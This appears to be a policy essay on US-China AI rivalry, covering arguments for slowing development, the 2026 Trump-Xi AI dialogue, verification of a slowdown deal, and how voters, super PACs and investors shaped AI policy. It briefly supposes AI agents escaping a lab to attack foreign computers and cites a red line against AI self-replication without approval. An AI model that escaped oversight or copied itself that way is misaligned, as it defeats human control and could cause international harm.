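But the same argument can also support slowing down. If progress is about to become that fast, developers will also find it harder to check that each model is safe before it builds the next. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, given the importance of factories, energy, alliances and logistics. Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, the United States would not obviously still control it.

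Parrack, at the research organisation Forethought, makes the most direct case that the United States has room to slow down. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is having nine times as much computing power as China, and that the United States keeps this advantage while a lab waits. As AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly determines how many AI researchers a country can run and how many experiments they can do at once. The United States could therefore go slowly through the dangerous stage and still move faster than China afterwards.

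Parrack considers several ways this could fail. China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American labs shared the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project using all of China's computing power. Export controls might also collapse during the slowdown, or the United States might misjudge its lead and lose it.

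In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The United States leads China by only four to nine months, so it couldn't slow down for that long without falling behind. It would have to lengthen its lead, for instance through tighter export controls, or get China to slow down as well.

Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk from AI very small, which is why the AI Futures Project wants an international deal. Under the project's plan, the United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American labs would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing the race.

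The answer depends on the kind of rule. Light duties add a small cost to each model, which matters less as training gets more expensive. A timed delay has a known length, so a government can compare it with the American lead and shorten it if China gets close, although the delays add up if every generation of models has to wait. An open-ended pause would eventually use up any lead if China kept developing its models. It is therefore consistent to support compulsory audits and a 60-day wait but oppose a pause. The evidence about the lead is a good reason to oppose a long pause by the United States alone, but not to oppose safety tests.

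### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

An agreement with China would change all of these calculations. Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, but they have not agreed on any limit to how fast companies may develop it or how powerful they may make it.

In Beijing in May, the United States and China only discussed holding a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. In Washington on 25 September, they agreed to hold it, under the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the first meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

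Reports differ on what Trump and Xi agreed on AI at their summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI safety, but *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) says the two sides only agreed to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Xi called for AI to stay under human control, and Trump said he meant to leave regulation "exactly where it is".

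The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or only that an officer approves a machine's list of targets.

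These steps could still be useful. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American lab and attacked Chinese computers, a working channel might stop Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But neither the dialogue nor the channel requires anyone to test a model or delay a release.

### What each side could check

How easily one country could catch the other breaking a deal to slow down depends on what the deal limits.

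Released models are the easiest to check. American and British officials tested Kimi K3 without going to China, and anyone can examine an open-weight model. But outsiders can't use these tests to learn about stronger models that a lab hasn't released, and those matter most for Amodei's speed limit.

Computing power is the next easiest. As Astral Codex Ten explains, tags on chips could let governments track where the chips are and how people use them. Tags would also help to stop smuggling. An agreement could then limit how many chips each country uses for AI research. Smuggled chips and chips made without tags would not be counted, and a system that covers only American chips would miss more as China makes more of its own.

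Activity inside a lab is the hardest to check. An inspector would have to find out whether researchers were using a new model to improve the next one, which could look much like ordinary programming. Amodei would rely on the outside evaluators in the September plan, who would resemble the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. That might work among American companies, but an arrangement between the two countries would require each government to let foreigners who might be spies into the labs it most wants to protect. A neutral third country could perhaps supply the inspectors, but neither government has publicly accepted that.

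Each side also has specific reasons to distrust the other. American officials can point to smuggled chips and the distillation campaigns. The chip controls in Amodei's plan give the Chinese government reason to suspect that "safety" is a way to keep China behind.

Researchers from the two countries have kept talking despite the rivalry. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of dialogue since 2019 and written a joint glossary of AI terms, according to China Focus. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, scientists from both countries agreed on five "red lines", including that AI should not copy itself without human approval. These talks give the governments some shared vocabulary for a deal. But several of the Chinese institutions involved have close ties to the state, so Western partners can't always tell whether they are hearing an independent opinion. The Americans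 who take part also have little influence in Washington.

Even if inspections worked perfectly, the two governments would still have to agree on who stays ahead. If both countries slowed by the same amount, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the deal lasted. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. A common ceiling on capability would be easier for China to accept, because Chinese labs could keep advancing until they reached it. But it would require the United States to give up the lead that American opponents of regulation most want to protect.

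## Do public and investor views change what the two governments do?

Public and investor views do change what the two governments do, but unevenly. American voters have stopped data centres and helped to protect state AI laws, but they haven't yet got a federal safety law. Investors have had more success talking to officials than spending on elections. In China, complaints can lead regulators to act when many people share a visible grievance. The state directs much of the investment itself.

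### When policy follows the majority

Popular proposals often fail in the United States. *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a 2014 paper by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. Even when about 80 percent of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43 percent of the time. After accounting for the views of rich Americans and organised interest groups, Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income Americans had almost no effect.

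Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien disputed that conclusion in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). In the same data, middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals, which makes it hard to tell whose views affected policy. They disagreed on 185, and the rich got their way on 53 percent of those. With so few cases, chance could explain a result that close to 50 percent.

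For AI, the influence of the rich may matter less than that of organised groups. Most investors in Just Capital's small surveys wanted more oversight, as did most of the public, but the groups that lobby hardest have often wanted less. Gilens and Page found that organised groups had substantial influence, and the dispute about the influence of the rich largely doesn't challenge that finding.

Politicians also seem to follow opinion more closely when voters care about an issue. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies in the US. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues. Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies tend to win when the public isn't paying attention. If he is right, AI companies should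 have lost influence in 2026, as AI became a campaign issue.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). AI came last, at 1 percent, when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In NBC's exit poll, voters were most concerned with the economy (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

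Cygnal works for Republicans, who had a reason to play down an issue that Democrats were using against them. But a September poll had the same result, and it was for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who campaigns for AI safety rules and would surely have preferred AI to rank higher. AI ranked last of 13 issues among 1,502 registered voters, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026).

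CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which over half of voters said data centres were a major factor. This seems to contradict both polls, but a voter can name many major factors and only one main reason. CBS also asked about data centres rather than AI, and someone who worries that a data centre will raise their electricity bill might well call that an economic issue when choosing from a list.

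One percent of voters can still decide a close race. If they all switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the gap between the candidates would change by two percentage points. But most people who voted because of AI probably didn't switch, since they may have preferred the same party anyway. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

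Polls that ask how people would vote on a single issue may not predict how they vote in elections, where candidates also have a party and positions on taxes and immigration. For example, Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a 2024 poll in which 76 percent of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI.

### What candidates ran on

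Democrats evidently thought that attacking technology companies would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding the industry to account, and estimated the spending at about $60 million, or roughly $440,000 per race. It found only two Democratic advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight argues that this shows the message works, because campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them.

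The argument is reasonable, but the most common advertisements linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, rather than discussing safety rules. Some candidates did warn of AI's dangers or call for a pause on data centres. Tech Oversight also wants Democrats to take up its cause, so it has a reason to include borderline cases in its count.

Public opinion changed policy most directly on data centres. Voters in 41 local contests passed 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Mills reports only one exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. Local votes on data centres are likely to be held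 where people are already angry about them, so the 40 results out of 41 against data centres overstate opposition in the country as a whole.

Local opposition had an effect without an election. It blocked or delayed $98 billion of data center projects in the second quarter of 2025, according to research by Data Center Watch that Fortune (2025) cites.

Politicians adjusted to opposition to data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had also become more sceptical of data centres before the election, but this was evidently not enough to save him in a bad year for his party. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had become more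 sceptical too, and he won.

It is less clear that the public prefers either party on AI overall. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI. But in the AP-NORC poll of the same month, more adults trusted neither party than trusted either one. Only about half of Democrats thought their own party was better on AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

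The new Congress can investigate the administration, use spending bills as leverage and block nominees. It can also pass a safety law, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. The election therefore gives supporters of regulation more power to bargain than to legislate. Democrats who won by talking about electricity bills may not use that power to push for model testing.

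### What the campaign money bought

Much of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Two networks dominated:

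| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Who pays | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | Anthropic and donors such as its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Biggest fight | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Alex Bores |

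Anthropic's own gifts went to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

GZERO Media explains that Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. Fairshake raises a huge sum, punishes a few opponents and rewards friends in both parties to make other politicians cautious. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes Leading the Future's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them.

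Bores was the obvious target because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act. He lost the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress, although his supporters in the industry outspent his opponents by about two to one. Fortune (2026) puts total spending at $27 million, while Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two main networks alone.

Leading the Future could present Bores's defeat as a warning to other politicians, but it didn't get a friendlier candidate. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and told both companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Two networks spent on opposite sides, so nobody can say how many votes either changed.

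Win rates are a poor guide to what a committee achieved, because a committee can raise its rate by backing safe candidates without changing any result. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

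The opposite claim, that voters punished the industry, also needs care. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts 12 competitive races in which the side backed by crypto or AI money lost nine, at a cost of $74.7 million. But $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in a single Senate race in Ohio. These are the larger sums that groups focused on AI spent in the same set of races:

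| Race | Group and amount | Side it took | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million | For Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million | For Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | For Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | For Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
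| Colorado, 8th district | You Can Push Back, $977,000 in the primary | For Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Won |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Against Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Won |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
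| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | For Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |

In every race except Nebraska's, where no main contender was a Democrat, the group that sided with the Democrat won. The Republicans backed by Public First in Alabama and Leading the Future in South Carolina both lost to Democrats. The table therefore mainly shows that Democrats had a good year. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so her connection with the industry may have hurt her, but she might have lost anyway.

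The advertisements rarely asked voters to decide about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency committees in the Illinois primaries mostly promised to fight Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) says that the spending still made AI a more visible issue, which by Culpepper's argument works against an industry seeking light rules.

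The committees seem to have responded by holding back in the general election. Sledge reports that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, while all the primaries had received $50.7 million. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Altman may be too pessimistic, because such a committee exists mainly to frighten politicians it never targets. If a legislator quietly drops a bill, no election result will show it. The best evidence against a strong effect is that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, four months after Leading the Future launched with about $100 million. But the governor first negotiated the bill down to something close to California's law, so industry pressure may have weakened it without stopping it.

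### Lobbying, government posts and the cost of capital

The debate over federal preemption of state AI laws shows how public opinion and organised interests can work together. In a May 2025 poll listed by Public Citizen, nearly three in five likely voters, including half of Republicans, opposed a ban on state AI regulation. Weeks later, the Senate removed the ban from the tax bill. Public opposition alone probably wouldn't have been enough, but many Republican governors also objected, so Republican senators could side with the majority of voters without opposing every organised group.

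That autumn, Congress again declined to block state AI laws, this time by leaving the measure out of the defence bill. Among Trump's own voters, 43 percent opposed including it and 25 percent supported it. Trump then tried to block the state laws by executive order, which needed no vote. Public opinion seems more effective at stopping Congress than at stopping a president, and least effective at getting a new law written.

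Investors have access to the president that most voters lack. Transformer lists several who took government posts or had close ties to people who did. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan were both White House advisers on AI. Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance once worked for one of Peter Thiel's venture capital firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

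A president may appoint investors because he already agrees with them, so their appointment doesn't prove that they changed his mind. The order of May 2026 is better evidence of influence, because Trump cancelled it after Sacks intervened and later signed a weaker version. Donations are harder to connect to decisions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but each donation was less than half a percent of the fund's record $239 million.

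Investors can also influence policy without speaking to officials. If they expect new rules to reduce profits, they will demand a higher return before lending to AI companies or buying their shares. A company that borrows $10 billion to build data centres pays $100 million more a year if its lenders raise the interest rate by one percentage point. A government that wants those data centres might then soften its rules.

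This pressure can start with voters. Investors sold AI shares after the November election partly because they thought Democrats would slow data centre construction. The fall in share prices hasn't visibly changed any federal AI rule, but even if Congress never passes a safety law, local votes could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. This would be a crude substitute for a safety law, since a shortage of data centres delays useful models as well as dangerous ones.

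### Who promoted the race argument

Transformer's history of the race argument draws on a forthcoming paper by four researchers and journalists, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They traced what technology companies and investors told the US government about China in hearings, advertisements and policy papers, and compared it with what those companies wanted from the government.

In 2017, Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the AI race and warned that uncoordinated state laws would let China "surge ahead".

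Defence contractors made the same argument for a different purpose. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022.

These cases show that companies used the race argument when it suited them, but not how often it worked, because the article doesn't compare successful campaigns with failed ones. The argument failed at least once, when supporters of preemption invoked China to argue for their ban and the Senate removed it anyway. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America therefore overstates the argument's power in saying, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

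Officials also had their own security reasons. In 2017 China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence circles immediately took notice. Officials did not believe everything companies told them. One who looked into Altman's story concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". The industry is even less likely to have been behind the 2022 export controls, which reduced American chipmakers' sales. A trade body for companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted stronger controls.

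Independent advice is hard to separate from lobbying, however. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission that recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in its 2021 report. Some of the officials who designed the controls had worked at CSET, which received money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation with links to Anthropic. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder. Officials with such backgrounds may sincerely fear China, and may be right to, but their advice still comes from a network of people who share a particular view.

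Disagreements between investors make it easier to see who has influence. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Anthropic wants to stop those sales. Biden's policy was closer to Anthropic's position, and Trump's has mostly been closer to Nvidia's. Amazon is on both sides, as a large investor in Anthropic and a member of the trade body that resisted tighter controls. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded You Can Push Back, which supports AI regulation, while other technology investors funded Leading the Future.

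People can use the argument that the United States must stay ahead of China to support nearly any policy. David Sacks used DeepSeek's success to defend the repeal of Biden's AI order, which he said had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the rivalry to argue for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy, then started a fund that invests in both. The argument gives officials a reason to act, but the people they listen to can influence what they do.

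### How complaints reach Chinese regulators

People in China can't vote out the officials who write AI rules, but officials have reason to listen to them, because a local grievance can turn into a protest that can end an official's career. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested this in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016) by sending requests for help with hardship to the websites of more than 2,000 county governments. About a third of the counties responded, and counties were noticeably more likely to respond when the message threatened collective action or a complaint to higher authorities.

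The Chinese government also limits what people can do about their complaints. Gary King, Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. This lets officials learn what people are angry about while preventing them from organising. China has no equivalent of Public First or Leading the Future.

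Public anger has nevertheless affected rules on algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery platforms set deadlines so tight that riders broke traffic laws to meet them. The rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require platforms to protect workers' interests when algorithms assign orders or set pay and hours. The Carnegie Endowment says journalists helped shape those rules.

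Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Guo Bing, a legal scholar in Hangzhou, sued a wildlife park in 2019 for requiring visitors to scan their faces, and won. China's highest court restricted facial recognition in 2021. Since June 2025, national rules have generally barred companies from making a face scan the only way to prove one's identity if another method would work. Guo's case drew wide attention, but officials were also writing a general privacy law at the time, so it is hard to say how much his lawsuit contributed to these restrictions.

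Public consultation is the most formal way for views to reach the Chinese government. The Cyberspace Administration usually publishes a draft and invites comments for about a month, as it did with the generative AI rules in 2023. Because it rarely publishes the comments, outsiders can't compare the influence of ordinary people with that of companies and scholars. The final version of the 2023 rules removed duties that developers had complained about, which suggests that organised interests influence policy in China too.

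These routes work best for harms that people have already experienced. A parent can complain about a chatbot that flirts with a child, and a delivery rider can complain about a deadline, but nobody can yet complain about a pathogen that a future model might help to design. This may be one reason why China's rules on AI companions are detailed while its rules on catastrophic risks are mostly voluntary. American voters also reacted more strongly to data centres near their homes than to the prospect of losing control of AI, but in the United States campaigners can try to change that.

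### When the state directs the investors

Unlike American investors, who try to influence government plans, Chinese investors more often try to predict them. The Chinese state finances priority industries through its own funds. The third phase of its main chip fund, launched in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). State bodies also hold small stakes with special rights in some private companies. In 2021, a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint a director.

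Private investors have little protection if the Chinese government changes its mind. In November 2020, regulators stopped what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the financial technology company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Investors who saw this have good reason to invest in what the plan favours, as the Chinese fund managers who invested in Chinese-made chips were doing in 2026.

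But falling share prices can sometimes make Chinese regulators back down. In December 2023 a draft rule to limit spending in online games cut nearly $80 billion from the market value of Tencent and its rival NetEase. Regulators promised within days to reconsider, and the draft disappeared from their website the next month. The economy was weak at the time, and officials were trying to win back investors' confidence. In similar conditions, they might also drop a rule that threatened China's AI companies, though they would probably resist longer if they thought public order was at stake.

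### Do leaders cite the other country's public or markets?

When American and Chinese leaders mention each other's country, they mostly talk about its companies, technology and government. Trump called DeepSeek's success in January 2025 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and Sacks asked whether China would impose the same rules. Neither remark depends on what the Chinese public wants. Most Americans who make the race argument seem unaware that Chinese survey respondents want AI regulated about as much as Americans do.

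Some people in Washington bring China into arguments about American public opinion. Doug Kelly, the head of the American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. But people who worry about their water and electricity bills have their own reasons to oppose data centres, whether or not such a campaign exists. Kelly's claim gives officials a reason to ignore domestic opinion, because it makes that opinion look like a foreign threat.

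Chinese state media compare the two publics more often, but to praise Chinese policy, not to justify a particular rule. Xinhua, for example, explained why people in China are more optimistic about AI. People who work on policy in China seem to pay more attention to the American government. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a line about a race for "global dominance". When the plan came out, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said it made arguing for safety guardrails in China very hard, according to Transformer.

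The American public had little influence on that opening line, since most Americans prefer careful AI development to a lead over China. Chinese officials who judge American intentions by what the White House publishes may expect the United States to race harder than its voters want. They could learn more from Congress in 2027, if the new majority responds to voters' unease by passing a law that binds American labs.
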